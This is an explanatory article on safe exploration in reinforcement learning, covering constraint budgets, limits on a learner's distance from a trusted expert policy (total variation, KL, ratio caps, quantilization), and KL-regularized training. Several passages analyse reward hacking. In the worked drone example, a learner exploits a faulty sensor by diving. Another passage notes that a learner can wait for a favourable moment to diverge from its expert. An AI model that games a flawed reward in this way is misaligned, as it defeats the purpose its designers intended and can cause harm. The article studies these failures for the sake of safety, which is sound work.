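# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning near an expert policy

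## Exploration, accidents and the use of an expert policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Without being shown the right action, the program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, points out that most of the method's successes so far came in simulators. A crash in a simulator does no damage, but some trials on a physical robot or a power grid do. Safe exploration is the study of how to keep that damage within limits while the program continues to learn by trial and error. One family of methods starts from an expert policy, a way of doing the task that people already trust, and limits how far the program can depart from it.

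### States, rewards and values

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a quadcopter's position, speed and tilt. In each state the program picks an *action*, which for a quadcopter is the power for each rotor. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The *learner* is the policy being trained. If the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a *Markov decision process*. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a single flight, after which the environment resets.

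The learner tries to maximize the total reward to come, not just the reward of the next step. Most work *discounts* this total by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 instead of infinity. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total when the learner starts in that state and follows the policy. The value of an action is the same quantity when the learner takes that action first and then follows the policy. The learner does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them from experience.

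### Why a learner has to explore

A learner has experience only of the actions it has tried. Suppose a quadcopter has two routes to a landing pad, one worth 5 and the other worth 8, and the learner initially estimates both at zero. It happens to fly the first route and raises its estimate for that route. If it then always makes the *greedy choice*, the action with the highest estimated value, it will never try the second route. To find the better route, it must at some point choose an action with a lower estimated value. *Exploration* means acting in order to learn, even though this may reduce immediate reward. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise makes the greedy choice.

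Epsilon-greedy explores *across* episodes. The training algorithm occasionally inserts a random action to improve the policy in later episodes. A policy may also explore *within* an episode, as when a drone tests the wind before landing. This kind of exploration is part of the skill itself and continues after training ends. Most research on safe exploration concerns the harm that the first kind causes over the course of training, though the two kinds are harder to distinguish in a system that keeps learning after deployment.

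*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observed that common exploration schemes do nothing to avoid danger. For example, a learner might follow a 100-step path along the edge of a cliff, where one of the four possible moves at each step leads over the edge. Even if the learner already knows the way and its greedy choice is always to walk straight on, choosing uniformly at random for 10% of its actions gives it a 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% chance of falling at each step. Over the whole path, the chance of falling is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92%, ignoring the small detours that random sideways steps would cause.

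Even with exploration reduced to 1% random actions, the learner still falls in about 22% of episodes. To keep falls below one in a hundred episodes, it can take at most roughly one random action every 2,500 steps, or one every 25 episodes, and at that rate it discovers very little.

Exploration can cause accidents even when it isn't random. Some methods treat an untried action as good until the data show otherwise, so a learner using one would step off the cliff because it had never done so before. Amodei and colleagues add that following one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than scattered random actions, because carrying out a bad plan is worse than making a single mistake.

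### Safe afterwards, or safe throughout

With exploration switched off, the same learner walks the cliff path from end to end and never falls. Its finished policy is safe, even though it fell repeatedly during training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning by constraints that hold during "the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is important because this learner would meet a constraint against falling only in deployment.

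Researchers state the difference exactly with a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a second signal, a cost, that measures harm separately from reward. J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π in an episode, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is a *cost budget* that a person chooses. If a fall from the cliff has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the chance of falling, which is 0.92 for the learner above. A budget of 0.01 would permit one fall in a hundred episodes. In Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, simulated robots steer through clutter and incur a cost of 1 for every step with an unsafe contact. The usual budget is 25 per episode.

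A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving earns the most. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the learner from learning anything. Ray and colleagues note that nobody can tell beforehand which penalty will produce the safety they want.

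The formalism limits expected cost, which is an average, so a policy that incurs 25 units in every episode meets a budget of 25, and so does one that incurs nothing in nineteen episodes and 500 in the twentieth. Variants therefore limit the probability of a very costly episode, or the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. Someone also has to write the cost function, and critics say this only moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues concede that errors in the cost function can produce unsafe behaviour. They reply that a rule such as not striking a human carries over from one task to the next, whereas a reward for assembling widgets does not, and that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs.

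The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d does not specify when it has to hold. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) impose it on the policy π_n that the learner uses in every episode n. Within that limit, they try to keep *regret* small, which is the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that respects the budget. They allow the learner to perform poorly for a while, but not to exceed the budget, even in the first episode.

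Algorithms that satisfy the weaker demand often fail the stricter one. Ray and colleagues tested several on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym and scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, scored 1 on every measure. A version of PPO that adjusts its penalty as it learns finished close to the budget, with an excess of only 0.026, but it earned only 0.24 of PPO's reward. Its cost rate, meaning the cost per step over all of training, was 0.245, about a quarter of PPO's. Some of that cost fell within the budget, so the figure is not a count of breaches. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which aims to respect the budget at every update, did worse on safety, with an excess of 0.593 and a cost rate of 0.646, but it earned 0.784 of PPO's reward.

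Later experiments had similar results. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), CPO and another method called LAMBDA took about 1.5 million of 5 million training steps to meet the budget of 25. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that CPO was over the limit on two Safety Gym tasks even after learning had settled.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) plots the running total of violations as a standard learner trains. The total climbs, then levels off once the learner commits few new violations, and the level it reaches measures the harm done during training. With a filter that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones, the total stayed at zero in both tasks and all five repetitions. Many benchmarks would barely show this difference because, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in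 Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), their measures either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it.

### Six remedies, and which of them need an expert

Engineers often prevent accidents during exploration by writing rules for specific dangers. For example, they might program a robot helicopter to override its policy and gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. But nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a system that runs a power grid. Their paper describes six approaches that are more general.

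Two of these approaches need no expert. *Risk-sensitive criteria* change what the learner maximises, for instance to worst-case performance, or to average performance minus a penalty for variance. *Simulated exploration* moves the dangerous trials into a simulator, after which the learner behaves more cautiously in the real world. Some real exploration remains, because no simulator captures everything.

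*Bounded exploration* lets the learner act freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm or leaves time for recovery. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, but the paper's example relies on "a human or another policy" to rescue it, so it already assumes an expert is available. *Trusted policy oversight* makes that dependence explicit. It requires a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and it permits only actions from which the trusted policy could still recover, according to the model. The helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull it out in time.

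*Human oversight* puts a person in the expert's place to check risky actions before the learner takes them. But the learner may propose far more actions than a person can review, or propose them too fast. It would have to judge which actions to ask about and find something harmless to do while it waits.

Demonstrations use the expert earlier. If people supply examples of near-optimal behaviour, the learner may copy them and need little exploration. If it still has to explore, the examples can provide a baseline policy, and the designer can limit how far exploration strays from it. This limit defines a *band*, the set of states, actions or policies close enough to the expert for the learner to try.

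### Where experts come from, and what trust requires

An expert policy can come from people, whose recorded driving or piloting a program imitates, or from engineers who write a controller by hand, such as the helicopter's climb routine. Wendl and colleagues train expert policies in two other ways. The first uses simulators, assuming a known bound on the gap between simulator and reality, and requires the policy to stay within the cost budget in every environment inside that bound. The second uses *offline data*, records of past operation, and penalizes the policy whenever it leaves the situations those records cover.

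An expert policy need not be good at the task. Trusting it means believing that it stays within the cost budget. A delivery drone that flies at walking pace and lands whenever there is a breeze could qualify, but an ace pilot who crashes once in fifty flights could not. Wendl and colleagues describe their expert policy as "suboptimal yet conservative". An earlier paper by García and Fernández, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, began from "suboptimal albeit robust behaviors" and improved on them in car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

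Doing nothing is not always safe. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. An expert policy also has to be trustworthy in the states that exploration reaches. For example, an expert that has only flown level may be no help to a learner in a dive.

A method can guarantee more if it starts from a safe policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds constraint violation throughout training, with high probability, if the initial policy is safe. Otherwise, violations only shrink towards that bound, so the learner still does damage early in training.

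### The price of staying close

In the cliff example, suppose an expert forbids only the step over the edge. The learner can then try the other three directions as often as it likes without falling. But if a staircase at one point leads down the cliff and halves the journey, the learner will never find it, because the first stair lies in the forbidden direction. The best policy inside any band can at most equal the best policy overall, and narrowing the band can only make its best policy worse or leave it unchanged. A wider band may include the staircase, but it also includes more of the drop. Where a fall is final, a learner that keeps trying everything will eventually take the fatal step, so we cannot simply widen the band until it includes every action.

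The ceiling is what a learner could reach with unlimited time, but real training budgets are short. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compared methods on four control tasks and found that, within a limited number of trials, those with a safe expert to build on tended to be both safer and better at the task. Methods without an expert had to learn about danger by encountering it. The advantage depended on how well the expert suited the task. Simply adding the learner's action to the expert's worked on the easier problems, but on more complex ones a poorly matched expert could bias the learner and slow it down.

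## How distance from the expert is measured

To keep a learner inside a band, a program needs a definition of distance from the expert that it can compute. Some definitions use the states the learner enters, and others use its actions or the probabilities of those actions. The definitions differ most in how they treat events that almost never happen under the expert. Suppose an expert policy flies a delivery drone and crashes it in one episode out of a million. Limits on these distances can then be compared by how often a learner could crash without exceeding them.

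### Limits on states and on actions

The simplest rule lets the learner enter only states that the expert visits. If the expert never flies low over a road, the learner may not either. This rules out any disastrous state that the expert never enters, provided the learner can predict where its actions lead. But an expert that crashes even one time in a million does enter the crash state, so the rule, taken literally, permits crashes and doesn't limit how often the learner has them.

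In practice, designers work from records of the expert. Ten thousand recorded flights have only about a 1% chance of including the crash, so a rule based on them would very probably forbid it. The records would also lack many harmless states that the expert happened not to reach, and the rule would forbid those too.

For continuous controls such as rotor power or steering, a designer can instead limit the distance between actions by requiring |a − a_E| ≤ δ, where a is the learner's action and a_E is the expert's action in the same state. A program can check this at every step. However, this limit alone doesn't bound the probability of a crash, because if a harmful action lies within δ of the expert's, the learner may take it every time. For example, a car that holds a heading two degrees away from the expert's is 3.5 metres off line after 100 metres, which hardly matters on an empty airfield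 but is about the width of a lane on a road. To guarantee safety with δ, the designer must also know how fast harm grows with distance from the expert's action.

### Total variation

The remaining measures compare probabilities. Write p for the learner's distribution over complete episodes and e for the expert's. *Total variation* is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and e give to any one event:

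TV(p, e) = max over events A of |p(A) − e(A)| = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − e(x)|

Total variation is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. It limits how much the probability of any event, including a crash, can differ between them, so the learner's chance of crashing is at most the expert's chance plus the total variation. If the expert crashes in one episode in a million and total variation is limited to 0.01, the learner's chance is at most 0.010001. Even if the expert never crashed, the learner could still crash in 1% of episodes.

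This allowance is especially dangerous when the reward is wrong. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that maximizes reward while keeping its total variation distance from a trusted policy under a limit. They prove that if the learner makes an action more likely than the trusted policy does, that action is optimal for the reward according to the learner's own model of the world.

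The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the learner's policy is the best one within the distance limit, but it raises the probability of an action that is not optimal. The learner could move a little of that extra probability to an optimal action. Lowering the first probability reduces the distance from the expert by at least as much as raising the second can increase it, so the new policy stays within the limit and earns more reward. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best.

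Suppose the drone's expert takes a slow route 70% of the time and a fast route 30% of the time, and almost never dives straight onto the landing pad. The slow route earns 5 and the fast route 8. Diving earns 20, because a sensor wrongly records the impact as an early delivery. With a limit of 0.01, the learner moves one percentage point of probability from the slow route to the dive. It adds nothing to the fast route, the improvement the designer wanted, because moving the point there would gain only a fifth as much.

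In Cohen and colleagues' view, people keep a learner near a trusted policy precisely because they expect the optimal behaviour for the reward to be bad. If the reward were sound, the theorem would be good news, because the optimal action would be the fast route. The theorem holds even if the trusted policy is perfect. The learner stays within the limit and the dive stays at about 1%, but all of that 1% goes where a faulty reward does the most damage.

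### KL divergence

*KL divergence* makes it expensive to raise the probability of rare events. With the learner's distribution first, it is

KL(p‖e) = Σ_x p(x) ln(p(x)/e(x))

For each outcome, the formula divides the learner's probability of producing it by the expert's and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by the learner's probability. The result is measured in *nats*. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the average amount of evidence an observer would get, when the learner is acting, that the actions came from the learner and not the expert.

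Moving one percentage point of probability always produces a total variation distance of 0.01. The KL divergence is about 0.0003 nat when an action's probability rises from 20% to 21%, but about 0.082 nat, more than 250 times as much, when it rises from one in a million to 1%.

To find out what a KL limit permits, throw away everything about an episode except whether the drone crashed. An observer with less information can't be better at telling the two policies apart. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) states this as the data-processing inequality, under which transforming data can only make two distributions harder to distinguish. If a is the learner's chance of crashing and b is the expert's, it follows that

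KL(p‖e) ≥ kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, use the same two-outcome formula to prove how much reward any learner must lose while it finds out which of several options pays best. Here it gives the highest crash rate that a KL limit allows. Set b to 0.000001 and raise a until the right-hand side reaches the limit:

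- For a limit of 1 nat, try a = 0.095. The first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000 ≈ 1.089 and the second is about −0.090, for a total of 0.999. The learner can crash in about 9.5% of episodes.
- For a limit of 0.01 nat, try a = 0.00157. The terms are about 0.01155 and −0.00157, for a total of 0.00998. The learner can crash in about 0.16% of episodes.

A learner can reach these rates if the crash depends on a single choice at take-off. It can change the odds of that choice, copy the expert in everything else, and use up the limit exactly. Pinsker's inequality, a common shortcut, gives a much looser bound. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states it as 2(a − b)² ≤ KL, which only shows that the crash rate is below about 71% for the larger limit and 7.1% for the smaller.

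Since b enters through a logarithm, making the expert much safer lowers the learner's maximum crash rate by a much smaller factor. If the expert crashed once in a billion episodes, a limit of 1 nat would still allow the learner to crash in about 5.9% of its own.

If the expert's probability b is exactly zero, the term a ln(a/b) is infinite whenever the learner's probability a is above zero, so every finite KL limit, even 1,000 nats, forces a to be zero. Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason for preferring KL to total variation where safety matters.

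The same property stops the learner from discovering anything the expert never does. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers a model whose reference policy never produces a correct answer to some question. No policy at a finite KL from the reference produces one either, so training can do no better than return the reference policy unchanged. In the cliff example, an expert that never steps towards the edge would keep the learner off the staircase forever. The protection also requires the expert's probability for an action to be exactly zero. Many learned policies give every action at least a tiny probability, and then only a finite, logarithmic penalty restrains the learner.

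The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(e‖p) averages over what the *expert* does, so crashes, which are rare for the expert, barely affect it. A limit of 1 nat on KL(e‖p) would let the learner crash in about 63% of episodes, and the divergence could stay finite even if the expert never crashed. The limit mainly stops the learner from abandoning things that the expert does often.

### Ratio caps and quantilization

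A *ratio cap* requires that p(x) ≤ M·e(x) for every outcome x, so no event can be more than M times as likely under the learner as under the expert. With M = 10, the drone crashes at most ten times in a million episodes, or 0.001%. For any non-negative measure of harm, the learner's expected harm is also at most M times the expert's. This holds however severe the worst outcome is, and even if nobody has specified the measure.

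In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilization*, a way to choose actions under such a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picking at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer for the drone could draw 1,000 flight plans from the expert, keep the 100 with the highest predicted reward, and fly one of those at random. The kept plans had a combined probability of about 0.1 under the expert, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 multiplies each by about ten. If a faulty reward ranks the crash above everything else, a learner that maximizes reward crashes every time it can, while the exact 0.1-quantilizer crashes once in 100,000 flights.

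No policy with the same guarantee gets more of the given reward than the quantilizer. The cap limits each plan to ten times its original probability, so a policy maximizes that reward by raising the best-ranked plans to the cap and giving the rest zero probability, as the quantilizer does.

The guarantee depends on whether the reward overrates or underrates actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what the designer wants into the reward that the program receives and a hidden remainder. If the remainder has an upper limit, the reward can badly overrate an action but not badly underrate one, and quantilization has the best worst-case guarantee. If the reward can badly underrate actions but not badly overrate them, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. If a learner gives any probability to an action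 that never appears in the demonstrations, there is no limit to how much it can lose.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learners that maximized the flawed reward. A quantilizer using the top 1% clearly beat simple imitation of the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The trained quantilizers only approximated the exact distribution, which may partly explain the weaker results. Only pinball met the conditions of the theorem, so the experiments support the theory only weakly.

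*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more practical objection that someone has to supply the trusted distribution, estimate how much harm it does and choose what fraction of its top-ranked actions to sample from. Shrinking the fraction appears to improve performance while it increases the risk, so a designer may keep shrinking it until something goes wrong. Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences. With a fraction of one tenth, expected harm can be up to ten times that of the trusted distribution, which may be tolerable only if the original harm is small.

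### One crash rate under four limits

Each limit below applies to the whole episode, and the expert crashes once in a million episodes.

| Limit on the learner | Highest crash rate it allows | Roughly one crash in | Multiple of the expert's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1% | 100 episodes | 10,000 |
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 11 episodes | 95,000 |
| KL of 0.01 nat | 0.16% | 640 episodes | 1,600 |
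| Ratio cap of 10 | 0.001% | 100,000 episodes | 10 |

The numbers in the first column are on different scales, so a KL of 0.01 is not the same distance as a total variation of 0.01. For the rare crash, the KL limit is about six times stricter than the total variation limit. But for an event that happens in half of the expert's episodes, the KL limit is looser, letting the learner raise the rate to about 57%, compared with 51% under the total variation limit.

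A ratio cap also differs from a very tight KL limit. A policy that meets a cap of 10 can have a KL divergence from the expert as high as ln 10, or 2.3 nats. With only a KL limit of 2.3 nats, the learner could crash in about 20% of episodes.

The *chi-squared divergence*, the learner's average of p(x)/e(x) − 1, lies between KL and the cap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend it in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) because it grows with the ratio, whereas KL grows only with its logarithm. A chi-squared limit of 1 would let the drone crash in about 0.1% of episodes.

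### How small departures add up

The limit can be set per step, because learners choose actions one step at a time, but small differences accumulate over an episode. Suppose the total variation between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities is at most 1% in every state. The learner then departs from the expert with a probability of up to 1% at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance that it never departs can be as low as 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it may depart in up to 63% of episodes. Many of those departures may be harmless, but the limit alone does not rule out a crash rate of 63%. To keep departures to 1% of episodes, the designer would have to allow only about 0.01% per step.

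For KL, the total over an episode follows from the *chain rule*. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The environment responds in the same way to both policies, so its factors cancel in the ratio p(x)/e(x), and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

KL(p‖e) = Σ_t E_{s_t ~ learner} [ KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_E(·|s_t)) ]

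Here π is the learner's policy, π_E is the expert's, and the average is over the states the learner reaches at step t. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states the same rule for language models, where each step adds a piece of text, and uses it to turn a per-step threshold into a limit on the whole sequence. For the drone, a KL of 0.01 nat at each of 100 steps adds up to 1 nat, which raises the permitted crash rate from 0.16% to 9.5%.

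The sum does not restrict when the learner departs from the expert. A learner with a total limit of 1 nat can copy the expert for 99 steps and diverge by the full nat on the last. Cohen and colleagues point out that such a learner can wait for a favourable moment, and they advise people who train language models to watch the total KL of an episode instead of the KL per step.

Per-step caps on the probability ratio between learner and expert multiply over an episode. With a cap of 1.1 per step, the learner can make some 100-step episodes nearly 14,000 times more likely than the expert would. A cap of 10 on the whole episode allows an average factor of only about 1.023 per step. Taylor's quantilizers have this problem when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly, because separate choices from the top tenth soon produce combinations that the expert would almost never produce.

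One remedy is to rank complete plans or policies instead of single actions, as Carey does in formalizing the simulated tasks. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead extends quantilization to decision problems with many steps, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with problem size. To do so, it assumes that costs at different steps are independent, which would fail if a particular combination of harmless-looking actions caused a disaster.

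### From single actions to total performance

The effect of many small departures on reward can be calculated exactly. Let V_E(s) be the value of state s under the expert. The *advantage* A_E(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then following the expert, minus V_E(s). The *performance difference lemma*, which *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularizaton* (2022) credits to Kakade and Langford, states that

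J(π) − J(π_E) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t A_E(s_t, a_t) ]

where J is the expected discounted reward. To see why, write each advantage as the average of the reward at that step, plus γ times V_E of the next state, minus V_E of the current one. When these terms are added along the learner's path, the value of every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What is left is the learner's total reward minus the expert's value at the start.

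The lemma also holds for cost. With a cost of 1 for a crash and no discount, an action's advantage is the amount by which it raises the chance of a crash if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra crash risk is the expected sum of these amounts along its flight. Two policies with the same action distances from the expert can therefore differ greatly in extra crash risk.

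The average is taken over the states the learner reaches, which nobody knows until the learner has been run. Beforehand, a designer can measure the average over the expert's states instead. *Muesli* (2021) bounds the error from this substitution. If α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state, the distributions of states they visit differ by at most 2αγ/(1 − γ), on a scale where 2 means no overlap. The learner's gain over the expert is at least the gain estimated on the expert's states minus 4α²γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage.

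With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the first bound is 1.98. A 1% difference per step is therefore consistent with a learner that spends almost all its time in states the expert never visits. The deduction from performance is nearly 4ε. Reducing α tenfold, to 0.001, lowers the first bound to about 0.2 and the deduction a hundredfold, to about 0.04ε.

These are worst cases. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm in the Safety Gym comparison, replaced the largest difference over all states with an average difference, which gives a tighter bound when the policies disagree in only a few states. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) derived a similar bound for episodes of limited length.

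### Similar actions with different consequences

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, using a flawed reward that put too much weight on the price of the drug. At any given moment, the policy behaved much like the original one, except that it more often gave slightly less insulin. But the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on the distance between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

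A strict KL limit on a whole episode restricts how far the probability of any outcome can move from its probability under the expert policy. In a long task, however, such a limit leaves the learner hardly able to change its behaviour. If the designer instead limits each step, the divergences add up by the chain rule, and the total becomes too large to protect anyone.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, so limiting its distance from the expert's is a graded version of the rule about visited states. With chi-squared divergence as the distance, they prove a lower bound on the policy's gain over the expert in the true reward. For example, if the flawed reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the true one on the expert's behaviour and the divergence is 1, a policy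 that gains more than 0.6 standard deviations over the expert in the flawed reward also improves on the expert in the true reward.

In the diabetes simulator, the original policy scored −72.6 thousand on the true reward. Training with a chi-squared penalty on action distributions gave −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than no training, while the same kind of penalty on state-action occupancy gave −47.6 thousand. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4 thousand. In a traffic simulation, the occupancy penalty had a much smaller advantage, scoring −1.15 against −1.29 for the action penalty, and both were far better than the original policy's −2.28.

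The comparison uses the best penalty weight for each method, which a designer who can't see the true reward would struggle to find. Occupancy also has a drawback specific to safe exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network on the states the learner has visited. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real drone would have to reach the bad states before anyone could measure that it had gone there.

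Even an exact occupancy distance may not separate good changes from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in small grid worlds: a safe one, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. It then looked for any penalty weight λ that would rank the third policy first. Write J_S, J_H and J_T for the rewards that the safe, exploiting and truly good policies earn under the flawed reward, and D_H and D_T for the last two policies' distances from the safe one. When the exploiting policy earns the most, λ has to satisfy

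(J_H − J_T)/(D_H − D_T) < λ < (J_T − J_S)/D_T

and the exploiting policy has to be the more distant of the two. In many cases no such weight existed, and with KL as the distance some settings had none in any of ten training runs. If the exploit is a small change in behaviour and the real improvement is a large one, a penalty on distance favours the exploit.

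## Limiting how far the learner's actions depart from the expert's

The most common way to keep the learner close to the expert is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between their policies from the reward at every step, so that the learner departs from the expert only where the gain in reward exceeds this penalty. Other methods cap the probability of each action separately, or move the learner back towards the expert after every update.

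### The price of a nat

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, give the usual form of the objective. With π for the learner's policy and π_E for the expert's, the learner maximizes

E_π [ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t − α KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_E(·|s_t)) ) ]

The *penalty weight* α is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. The learner ignores the expert when α is zero and copies it when α is very large.

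To find the best policy, take a single state and write Q(a) for the value of action a, which includes later rewards and subtracts later penalties. The learner has to choose the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − α Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π_E(a))

Since Q(a) equals α ln e^{Q(a)/α}, the two sums combine into one:

−α Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / (π_E(a) e^{Q(a)/α}) )

The quantities π_E(a) e^{Q(a)/α} don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

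π*(a) = π_E(a) e^{Q(a)/α} / Z

The policy π* gives each action a probability proportional to the expert's probability times the exponential of the action's value divided by the penalty weight α. If Z is the constant that makes these probabilities sum to 1, the objective for the learner's policy π equals α ln Z − α KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

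In a long task, the learner must estimate Q from experience, and Q changes as the policy changes. Algorithms therefore alternate between updating the estimate of Q and moving the policy towards π*.

Take the delivery drone again, with its 70% slow flights, 30% fast flights and one dive in a million. The values are still 5, 8 and a mistaken 20. The formula gives these policies:

| Penalty weight α | Slow route | Fast route | Dive | KL from the expert |
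|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.4% | 36.6% | 0.0004% | 0.01 nat |
| 3 | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0.01% | 0.12 nat |
| 2 | 34.2% | 65.7% | 0.09% | 0.28 nat |
| 1 | 7.0% | 60.3% | 32.7% | 4.4 nats |
| 0.5 | almost 0% | almost 0% | over 99.99% | 13.8 nats |

Lowering the weight α widens the band unevenly. As α falls from 10 to 2, the learner mostly shifts flights from the slow route to the fast one, as the designer intended. Lowering α from 2 to 1 multiplies the number of dives by 370. A rare action becomes more likely than a common one when α drops below the gap between their values divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the expert. For the dive and the fast route, that threshold is 12/ln 300,000, or about 0.95.

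With a weight of 0.8, the drone crashes in 91% of flights, whereas it would take the fast route in about 95% if diving were impossible. The fast route's share doesn't exceed about 80% at any weight, because dives become common before it can rise further.

If the highest and lowest values in a state differ by R, a penalty with weight α also keeps the learner from being more than e^{R/α} times as likely as the expert to take any action. Here R is 15, so the cap is about 4.5 at a weight of 10 and about 3.3 million at a weight of 1. A designer who doesn't know the spread of values in advance can't tell what cap a given weight will produce. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars also requires a weight a hundred times larger to keep the same cap.

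### A limit that moves with the learner

Many algorithms limit KL divergence without reference to any expert. A *trust region* confines each update to the neighbourhood of the policy that the learner had just before it. If π_k is the policy after k updates, the next one maximizes the estimated gain over π_k, subject to

E_{s ~ π_k} [ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s)) ] ≤ δ

The learner estimates the gain from an update on states that the current policy π_k visited, so the estimate is reliable only for policies similar to π_k. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) popularized limiting the KL divergence between the new policy and π_k to at most δ, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds a cost budget. A small δ makes it less likely that a single update ruins the policy.

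Limiting how far each update moves from the previous policy does not keep the learner near its starting point, even if it started as a copy of the expert. This is easiest to see with a penalty instead of a strict limit. If π_k replaces the expert in the formula for π*, each update multiplies the probabilities by e^{Q(a)/α} again. If the values stay fixed, k updates with weight α produce the same policy as a single update with weight α/k. A drone that starts as a copy of the expert and trains with a weight of 10 moves only 0.01 nat in its first update. After ten updates it dives in a third of its flights, and after twenty it almost always dives. With a strict limit δ, the learner would end up at the same policy after a different number of updates.

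### An expert that is falsely certain

A penalty for departing from a fixed expert requires the expert's action probabilities in every state the learner reaches. A hand-written controller can supply them, but a human expert usually provides only demonstrations. The standard solution is to fit a neural network that outputs a mean action μ_E and a variance σ_E² for each state, trained to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible.

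Rudner and colleagues found that the predictions of such networks become more certain farther from the demonstrations. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the predicted variance was small along the demonstrated paths and close to zero elsewhere. The networks are fitted only to demonstrated states, so nothing keeps the variance from shrinking in other states. In an unfamiliar state, the network's output is a guess, but the predicted variance implies almost complete confidence.

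The effect on the penalty follows from the formula for the KL divergence between two normal distributions. If the learner's action has mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is

ln(σ_E/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_E)²)/(2σ_E²) − ½

Suppose the learner's average steering command differs from the expert's by 0.3, and the learner's own variance is 0.01. The divergence is 1.9 nats if the expert's variance is 1, 4.5 nats if the expert's variance is 0.01, and 48 nats if it is 0.001.

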